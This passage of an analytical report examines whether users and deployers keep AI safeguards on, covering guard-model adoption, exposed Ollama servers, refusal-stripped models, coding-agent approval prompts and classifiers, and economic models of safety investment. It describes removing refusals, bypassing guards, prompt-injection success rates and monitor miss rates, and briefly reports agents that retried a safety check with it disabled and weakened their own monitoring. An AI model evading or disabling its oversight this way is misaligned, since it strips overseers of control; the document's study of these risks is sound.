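|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Chat model from Meta | 114.1 million |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard built on Llama 3.1 | 934,800 |
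| Gemma 2 | Chat model from Google | 22.7 million |
| ShieldGemma | Guard from Google | 864,300 |
| Llama 2 | Older chat model from Meta | 6.8 million |
| Llama 2 Uncensored | Version altered to refuse less | 2.6 million |

At face value, Llama Guard 3 had one pull for every 122 of Llama 3.1, and ShieldGemma had one for every 26 of Gemma 2. The guards seem to be gaining users quickly, since Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* page showed 30,600 pulls in March 2025 and the total grew about thirtyfold in the next fourteen months.

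But adoption probably doesn't account for all of this growth. Many obscure models in the same library have similar totals, between 800,000 and 900,000 pulls. NexusRaven, a specialised model that nobody had updated for two years, had 847,400, and a little-known variant of Llama 2 had 893,900. Automated downloads, for instance by people copying the whole library, could explain these totals. If about 850,000 of each guard model's pulls were automated, only about 85,000 would remain for Llama Guard 3 and 14,000 for ShieldGemma.

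Other errors go in the opposite direction. A company can download a guard once and use it to protect several models and millions of users. Ollama also doesn't count guards that companies rent or download from Hugging Face. Many people who use Ollama run a model only for themselves. Someone who uses Llama to summarise their own notes doesn't need a guard, so a low ratio among such users is not alarming.

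The pull counts therefore suggest that Ollama users install guard models much less often than chat models, and that guards are not installed automatically. Download ratios cannot measure the share of open-weight deployments that have a guard running.

Better measurements are possible, though each has a weakness. Researchers could survey deployers, but careful companies might be more willing to reply. Searching public code for programs that call a guard would show what developers build, but it would miss private products and could not show whether a guard is still on in the live service. Sending harmful test requests to a service would show whether it blocks them, but often not whether the refusal came from a guard or from the main model's training.

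### A scan of 175,000 exposed machines

By default, only programs on the same computer can use a copy of Ollama, a tool for running open-weight models, but its owner can open it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a report by the security research group SentinelLABS, describes a scan for machines opened this way. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

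The machines differed in how long they stayed online. About 36% appeared in only one observation, while another 13% appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The total is thus closer to the number of machines that were online at some point during the study than to the number online at any one time.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about one in 870 of the total, running standard "uncensored" system prompts that told the model to disregard its safety rules. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the deployer that applies to every conversation.

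SentinelLABS calls its figure a lower bound. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only prompts that appeared in the machines' replies. They would have missed operators who kept the same instruction in a separate application, or who installed a model already trained to stop refusing, which needs no special prompt. The scan doesn't establish an upper bound.

The scan also does not measure how many machines lacked a guard model. A guard usually runs in the deployer's application, which checks a request before passing it to Ollama. SentinelLABS contacted Ollama directly, so it could not see those checks. The scan therefore does not establish that the other 174,907 machines had working safeguards, or that all 175,108 lacked a guard.

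However, the difference may not matter to a stranger who finds one of these machines, because the stranger can also contact Ollama directly, bypassing any guard in the owner's application. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use the machines to write spam and phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. More than 48% of the machines also advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other software, which makes misuse more dangerous.

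Much of this harm would fall on the owners, so they have a strong incentive to prevent it. Some may have opened their machines deliberately, but many probably don't know that strangers can get in. A safeguard's private benefit helps keep it in place only if the person who controls it knows about the risk.

The scan also shows that adding guards later would be hard. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines, and many others were on home connections. A developer that wanted the operators of these machines to install a guard after an accident would often have no way to contact them.

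### Models with their refusals removed

The uncensored prompts do not undo a model's training, so the model may still refuse. People who want more reliable compliance can download a version with altered weights, and such versions have become common.

- WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with one popular technique. There had been about 600 in 2024.
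- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted a slightly broader group and found more than 6,500 there in July 2026.
- The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. The newspaper's report appears as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

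These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The last one comes from someone with an interest in showing that his tool is popular, but it is the only one of the three that reflects demand, averaging about 3,700 downloads per model. The number of models is a poor guide to the number of users, because one enthusiast can upload dozens that hardly anyone downloads.

It is even harder to find out what people do with these models, because they run on users' own computers, offline if need be, and the original developers can't see the conversations. NPR's examples range from pornography to a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. NPR also describes legitimate uses. Security researchers need models that will imitate attackers, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot.

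Safeguards built into a model's weights can still be removed. Refusal training takes more effort to remove than a separate guard, but the difference has become small. Reporters at the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google told the newspaper that the technique was a known challenge for all open models.

Most users don't need even those ten minutes, because once one person has altered a model and uploaded it, everyone else can download the result. For them, the removal cost $R$ in the decision rule falls to the time it takes to pick a different model from a list. Developers are working on training that resists tampering, but to protect the public it has to withstand the most skilled person who tries, since that person can share the altered model.

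The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested how open and closed models respond to terrorist requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the altered models as having almost no guardrails.

Most people nevertheless seem to keep the refusals. In Ollama's library, the six most popular models described as uncensored together had about 9.4 million pulls in May 2026. That was about five times as many as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma combined, but less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 alone. The International AI Safety Report offers the explanation that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

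The skill needed to remove refusals matters less each year, now that people can download models with the refusals already removed. Incentive probably matters more. Someone who uses a model to plan meals or fix spreadsheets rarely meets a refusal and has no reason to look for a version without them. Inertia therefore favours refusal training, which is built in, but works against guard models, which the user has to add. A careless deployer of Llama 4 will probably end up with the built-in refusals but no guard model.

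### A company that sells models without refusals

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, runs altered models on its own servers, so customers don't need a powerful computer. Its latest model is an altered version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Gizmodo suggests that the company hopes to attract developers annoyed by excessive refusals, particularly from Anthropic's Fable 5. Hugging Face's security team turned to an earlier GLM model for a similar reason.

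SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that Abliteration.ai also offers a moderation layer that customers can use to set their own rules. The company's page, *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), presents it as an advantage that customers get fewer refusals from the provider and keep the rules in their own application or in a "Policy Gateway", along with usage limits and audit records.

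This arrangement moves almost all of the protection from the model to a detachable layer and lets the customer decide whether to turn it on. The decision rule suggests that customers will use the controls that serve their own interests. A company that tests its clients' computer security has a strong private interest in recording what its staff do and stopping them from attacking the wrong target, so it might use the controls for both. It gains much less from blocking questions about nerve gas, which its staff are unlikely to ask, and a customer who wants to make nerve gas will leave that check off.

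Abliteration.ai keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Its founders may find such text abhorrent, but it could also bring the company lawsuits or public outrage. SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Without them, it can't reliably distinguish a security researcher from a criminal.

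Devon, a co-founder of the company, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly. Some security firms agree that the service is useful for this. Others prefer to adapt existing models themselves, which suggests that at least some legitimate demand doesn't depend on a public service with few checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

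### The case for letting deployers choose

A large part of the industry wants deployers to keep control over open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026, urges US policymakers not to restrict such models prematurely. Within days, LeMagIT counted 77 signatories in *Défense de l'IA open weight*, and Anthropic was the only major provider of language models that had not signed. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

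The signatories argue that organisations should be able to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and run them wherever they like. This reasoning applies well to safeguards. A toxicology laboratory and a homework app for children need different rules about poisons, and their operators know their users better than the model's developer does. If the developer imposed one filter on both, it would probably be too strict for the laboratory or too lenient for the children.

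The signatories also argue on safety grounds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and the refusals Hugging Face ran into during the July attack support this. The signatories say that when anyone can examine a model, more researchers can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. They add that relying on a few closed models is risky because those can also fail or be stolen.

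Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open-weight models, so the letter suits their business. But it concedes the main drawback, which is that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

The argument from local knowledge is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. The homework app's owner will choose good rules about poisons because parents would leave otherwise, but an anonymous operator of a public chatbot has no comparable incentive to block instructions for a chemical attack.

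Some defenders of open models go further than the letter. The developer of the removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. His argument is a serious objection to filters that block political opinions or unpopular ideas, but it is much less convincing against filters that block help with biological weapons.

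The letter does not mention guard models, and its case for open weights doesn't settle what the default should be. Meta or Google could publish a chat model with a guard already connected, much as Stable Diffusion came with its filter, and let deployers change the rules or switch the guard off. Deployers would have as much choice as they do now, but those who never think about safeguards would have a guard by default. Running the guard would take more computing power, though, and people would soon switch it off if it often refused harmless requests.

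A default of this kind would not stop people who deliberately choose an altered model. The Combating Terrorism Center's commentary says guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model and suggests placing obligations on companies that run models for others. Platforms that distribute the weights also have some influence. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but that thousands of altered models remain. Neither measure would affect a copy already on someone's laptop, but obligations on hosting companies would apply to a service like Abliteration.ai, whose customers never hold the weights and which can add a check for all of them.

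## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Their makers can see which safeguards are on while people work. Download counts for open-weight models don't include this information, so coding agents provide better evidence of whether people keep safeguards on. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover its own agent, Claude Code.

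The safeguard is a permission prompt. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent can read the relevant files freely, but before it changes a file, runs the test or downloads a missing package, it stops and shows what it is about to do. The programmer allows or denies the action. Anthropic calls this manual mode. The programmer can also tell the agent not to ask again about commands of the same kind, or choose a mode that bypasses nearly all the checks.

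A prompt uses almost no computing but takes a lot of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of these security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. At ten seconds each, a hundred prompts would take about 17 minutes. The waiting is often worse, because the agent stops until the programmer answers and so can't finish a long job overnight. The prompt therefore has a high running cost $c$ in the decision rule and a removal cost $R$ of one click.

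### How often users turn the prompts off

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets these figures as steadily growing trust, but they may also reflect who becomes an experienced user. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months after that date, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked the prompts from the start.

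The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a form of oversight, but users mostly interrupted to improve the work, most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting is also unlikely to stop a command that deletes a folder in less than a second.

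In August Anthropic published broader figures, with the data on users' settings dating from June 2026:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.
- 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system.
- Almost half of active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

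The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless command, so it overstates how many gave up the safeguard. The 25% is a better measure of removal. It is lower than February's 40%, but that figure covered only very experienced users, so bypassing had not necessarily become less common. Some of these sessions were probably safe, because programmers can run an agent in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable. Anthropic recommends bypassing the checks only in such an environment, but it doesn't report how many programmers used one.

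The 97% approval rate is hard to interpret by itself, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of plans. They may often do so because they want a different design, not because they see a danger. But the contrast suggests that people read a question when it is rare and clearly matters to them.

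Outside evidence is consistent with this. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, and 14.5% let it run any Python program. The latter is close to permission to do anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Most programmers keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless programmers, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in security worries.

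UpGuard also describes how users come to grant such broad permissions. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to stop asking about them, and the rule it proposes may cover far more than the user has seen. A user can therefore lose most of the safeguard one click at a time without ever deciding to work without it, and each rule stays in the file until someone removes it.

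Even some people who work on AI safety let coding agents run on their computers without any restrictions, reasoning that the agents are very useful and have not yet caused a catastrophe. That reasoning may be sound for one model but not the next, and people usually keep the same setting when the model changes.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the feature started as a preview in March 2026 and became available to all users in July.

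Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the programmer can undo the edits. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. As in Anthropic's weapons guards, the first stage uses less compute than the second. It outputs only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

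The classifier judges whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent prepares to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might otherwise argue persuasively for a bad action.

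When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it has to ask the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Error | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
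| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. This is a sensible trade for a safeguard that users can turn off, because at 8.5% they would soon go back to bypassing the checks. Even at 0.4%, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of a wrongful block, but the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

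The 17% is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who bypass all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully read every prompt.

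### The test with 1,053 testers

To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

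Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In this test, using both checks would have stopped barely more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

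The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because they weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't hurt them. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. A programmer whose company's database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real cases of overstepping tend to look like reasonable work, and the classifier does slightly worse on them.

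The study compared the classifier with people who had to answer many prompts, nearly all about harmless commands. It doesn't show how well the same people would do if they saw only the few commands a classifier flagged as suspicious. The decline over a session and the 39% rejection rate for plans both suggest they would do better.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto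 mode whenever he changes live infrastructure, so that he can check each action himself. Even if both methods were equally safe, sessions like his would make manual approval look worse.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, agrees that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation. He is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent data theft if the instructions for an ordinary-looking project included installing a malicious package.

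### What changed in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Three parts of the change could each affect whether people keep the safeguard. People who had used manual mode would see far fewer interruptions, Anthropic stopped charging customers on these plans for the classifier's computing, and users got the classifier without having to choose it.

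Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. That figure appeared a week before the new default took effect, so it cannot cover users whom the change switched to auto mode.

The end of the charge for the classifier probably matters least. Anthropic says the classifier used only a small number of extra tokens per action, and few programmers would have noticed the cost. It could matter more to a large company that pays for thousands of agents.

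The likely effect of the other two parts depends on what a user did before. Someone in manual mode would save a lot of time by switching to auto mode, but could already have done so in July. Users who hadn't switched by August may not have known about auto mode or may not have cared enough to change, so the default could determine which mode they use.

A user who bypassed all the checks already had no interruptions, so auto mode offers them protection in return for slightly slower work. The new default has little effect on such users because it doesn't override a mode they have set. At most, they get a single question about whether to switch. If many of them accepted, that would be good evidence that users will readopt a safeguard when it causes them little inconvenience.

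Gusto and the self-driving company Nuro both wanted a safeguard less tiresome than approval prompts before it was free or on by default. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. At Nuro, an engineer had begun building a substitute before auto mode existed. According to Vorwerck, his program sent each action to a small AI model, which approved about 90% of them and passed the sensitive ones to a person. But Anthropic picked both companies as success stories, so they don't show how common such demand is.

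Anthropic does not appear to have published usage figures from after the change. Even with complete figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the price change from that of the new default, because the individual and Team plans got both changes within a week. Usage from March to early August would be better evidence of how much users value fewer interruptions, because they then had to choose auto mode and pay for the classifier. Anthropic has not said what share of users did so.

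By late November, according to Anthropic, the default had expanded to cover sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for protected health data. Administrators can still turn it off. Auto mode also partly limits the harm from careless approvals. While it is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as permission for every Python program. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

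### The same problem in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It asks for permission less often because it needs approval only to go beyond the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which lets a second agent give or refuse that approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex performed 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of those seven, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

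OpenAI, like Anthropic, had seen users weaken the old prompts. A "sizable minority" of its own staff had allowed every command that began with "python". Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the tokens employees use in the Codex desktop app now come from Auto-review sessions. This probably overstates the share of employees who use it, since long unattended sessions consume the most tokens. OpenAI gives no figure for its customers. Willison quotes Anthropic employees who say that almost everyone there uses auto mode, but it is the default inside the company.

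The reviewer rejected 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct rejections, given how readily people approve dangerous commands.

The testing company Trajectory Labs compared the two products for Anthropic, running 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 19.03% of the attacks on Codex succeeded in its unrestricted mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with the checks bypassed, so most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models rather than the classifier. Auto-review, by contrast, cut the success rate against Codex by more than two-thirds. The results are a poor guide to which product is safer today, because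 the test left out both companies' own browser protections and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. They do show that a removable safeguard adds less protection when the model already resists most attacks.

Auto-review also has a visible running cost. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more turns in their company's usage statistics than the models the company had selected. The customer asks whether this counts towards paid usage and whether the reviewer can be disabled. One reply suggests going back to manual approval or loosening the rules. A single complaint doesn't show how many customers feel this way, but it shows how saving users' attention can add a new charge to their bill. When Anthropic stopped charging for its classifier, it removed this reason for switching the classifier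 off.

A coding agent, as well as its user, might get around a safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Anthropic describes an agent that responded to a failed safety check by trying again with the check turned off. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Neither auto mode nor Auto-review can guarantee protection against such behaviour, and OpenAI says its reviewer is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

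### Who benefits from the check

Most of these figures come from companies that sell coding agents. They have an interest in showing that people review commands badly, because an agent that rarely stops for approval is more useful and uses more paid computing. Outside data from UpGuard support the claim that users give agents very broad permissions, but there is no comparable outside evidence on how well the replacement for approval prompts works in daily use.

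Approval prompts mainly protect the person who answers them, or that person's employer. If an agent deletes the wrong database or publishes a password, the user has to deal with the result. The private benefit $b$ should therefore be high, and by the decision rule users should keep the prompts. Many users bypassed them anyway. The prompts interrupted them all day, while the accidents they might prevent were rare and easy to underestimate. A high private benefit may not be enough to keep a safeguard in place if it requires constant attention.

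Auto mode and Auto-review have an advantage over many other safeguards because they generally let users do what they want. Auto-review approves some risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. Auto mode is stricter about sending private data outside the company, but the user can switch modes or run the command by hand. Both systems mainly check whether the agent is doing what the user wants, so a correct block usually helps the user.

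A safeguard against weapons advice has to refuse what the user asked for, so users would have less reason to want it than to want auto mode, even if it were just as unobtrusive. If users keep auto mode, that will be an encouraging sign that people will keep safeguards that protect themselves, but only weak evidence that they will keep safeguards that protect others.

Some of the protection extends to people other than the user. In almost a fifth of the files that UpGuard examined, the agent could publish code changes without asking, so an attacker who took control of it might spread malicious code to other projects. A classifier that stops this protects those projects without placing any extra burden on the user. Employers can also make this decision for their programmers. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic.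 Employers have good reason to do this because they pay for the damage when an agent destroys their data. The owners of the other projects have no say in the setting, even though the agent could damage their code too.

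## How competition changes the choice

The decision rule treats a company's losses from false refusals, $f$, as fixed, but they depend on what rivals offer. A wrongly refused customer can only complain if every provider runs the same guard, but can leave if one provider drops it, which can raise $f$ for the companies that keep it. Competition can also raise the private benefit $b$, because a company may win customers by offering a safer product. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers notice and who is harmed when something goes wrong.

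### Rival developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between firms to develop a powerful AI system. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts $X_p$ into performance and $X_s$ into safety, it gets

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is the system's performance and $s$ is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance. $A$ and $B$ describe how productive the firm is, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a firm with three times the performance of its only rival wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1. But if any firm causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every firm loses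 $d$.

The exponent $\theta$ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If $\theta$ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the firm spends more on safety. If $\theta$ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. Jensen and colleagues treat a high $\theta$ as a large safety tax, because a firm that wants to stay safe must then give up a lot of performance.

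Jensen and colleagues used the model to test whether more expensive computing would make the race safer. When the firms are identical, it does only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. Higher prices make firms buy less computing for both safety and performance. Less spending on safety makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems make it less likely. If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by $c$, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the firm halves its spending, its odds fall by 29% when $\theta$ is 0, stay the same when $\theta$ is 1, and rise by 41% when $\theta$ is 2. Jensen and colleagues did not prove the result for the whole race, but they checked it by computer for many combinations of values.

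A guard model does not change the main model's performance, which suggests that $\theta$ is close to zero. If so, cheaper computing should make AI safer, because firms can afford more checking. But a more capable model can give an attacker more dangerous help whenever the guard misses a request, so $\theta$ may be well above zero even if the guard costs almost nothing to run.

As $\theta$ approaches zero, a firm no longer has to choose between a capable system and a safe one, except when it divides its computing budget. It may still spend too little on safety because it counts only its own losses. In the model, a safeguard that raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by a small amount $\Delta$ is worth $\Delta(q + d)$ to a firm whose chance of winning is $q$.

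Suppose two identical firms each have a 50% chance of winning and would each lose 0.5 in a disaster, and a safeguard makes a disaster one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth 0.01 to the firm that installs it and 0.01 to the rival. If a disaster would also cost the public 10, the safeguard is worth 0.12 in total. The firm will refuse to pay 0.015 for it, even though it is worth eight times that to everyone together. The value of $\theta$ makes no difference to this calculation. More competitors make the problem worse. With ten identical firms, each would count only a tenth of the firms' combined gain and none of the public's.

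### A developer and a specialist

Most AI products also pass through a chain of companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a chain of two. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings its safety to a level $g_0$. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and brings its safety to $g_1$. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest case depends only on the final level of safety.

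Suppose that revenue equals $g_1$, that the companies split it equally, and that each has a cost coefficient of 0.5. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{dev}} = 0.5\,g_1 - 0.5\,g_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = 0.5\,g_1 - 0.5\,(g_1 - g_0)^2.$$

Each extra unit of safety earns each company 0.5, but its cost rises with the amount a company has already added. Without regulation, each company therefore stops after adding 0.5, and the final safety level is 1.0.

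Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.95, which it already exceeds. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.95 with or without help. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to do all the work, which costs it 0.451 of its 0.475 in revenue. That leaves a tiny profit, so the specialist stays in business. The developer gets 0.475 without investing, compared with 0.375 before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.95.

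| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.95 for the specialist | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. The drop is largest just above 0.75, where safety falls by a quarter. A minimum below 0.75 has no effect, because the developer still earns more by investing as before.

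Rules for both companies can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each company would gain if the other did more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so, because each would gain by breaking its promise once the other has invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some firms ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for the specialist alone can backfire whenever the developer and the specialist both get some of the revenue. But the result depends on other features of the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that serves several competing specialists and finds that, in this model, a minimum standard for specialists never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simplified cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use and to how they treat competition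 and bargaining. Lawmakers therefore have reason to check whether a weak rule would backfire, but not to assume that it would.

### When the specialist can remove the safeguard

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist can add to the safety the developer provides but cannot reduce it. This assumption is reasonable when the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, but poor when the developer supplies a guard model, which the specialist can leave out.

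The following extension of the game is hypothetical and not one of the paper's results. Suppose the specialist can remove the developer's safeguard before adding its own. In the original game it would never want to, because the developer has already paid for the safeguard and each unit earns the specialist 0.5. But suppose each unit also costs the specialist 0.6 in computing and false refusals, while the safeguards it designs for its own product have no such cost. Removing the developer's safeguard then saves the specialist a net 0.1 per unit.

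The developer can predict this, so it doesn't build the safeguard. The specialist still adds 0.5, and final safety is 0.5 instead of 1.0. The developer's payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.25, but it would fall to 0.125 if the developer built a safeguard that nobody kept.

Most developers serve many specialists, and only some would remove the safeguard. If a share $x$ of them do, each unit of safety earns the developer an average of only $0.5(1 - x)$, and its best investment is

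$$g_0 = 0.5(1 - x).$$

If half of the specialists remove the safeguard, the developer invests 0.25. Products that keep it reach 0.75, the others reach 0.5, and the average is 0.625. If the developer still invested 0.5, the average would be 0.75. A third of the total decline therefore comes from the developer's lower investment, which affects only the specialists that keep the safeguard.

Removal also changes which rules work. In the original game, a rule requiring only the developer to add at least 0.6 raises final safety to 1.1, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.5. If the specialist can remove the safety that the rule made the developer add, the rule does not raise final safety in products where the specialist gains from removing it.

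The variant probably exaggerates the developer's reluctance. A developer that needs a guard for its own service can publish it at little extra cost, and doing so may improve the developer's reputation even if few people install the guard. Meta offers Llama Guard although it has no technical way to make anyone run it. But these motives give a developer more reason to publish a guard than to improve it for other companies' products. A developer that doubts whether specialists will use its guard has less reason to reduce false refusals in, say, German or medical conversations, and those refusals give specialists a reason to remove it.

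### An experiment with paired players

The models assume that companies calculate their best strategy, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by pairing online participants as rival companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

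Choosing Unsafe always earned more in the round than choosing Safe. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units instead of 1, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 instead of 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

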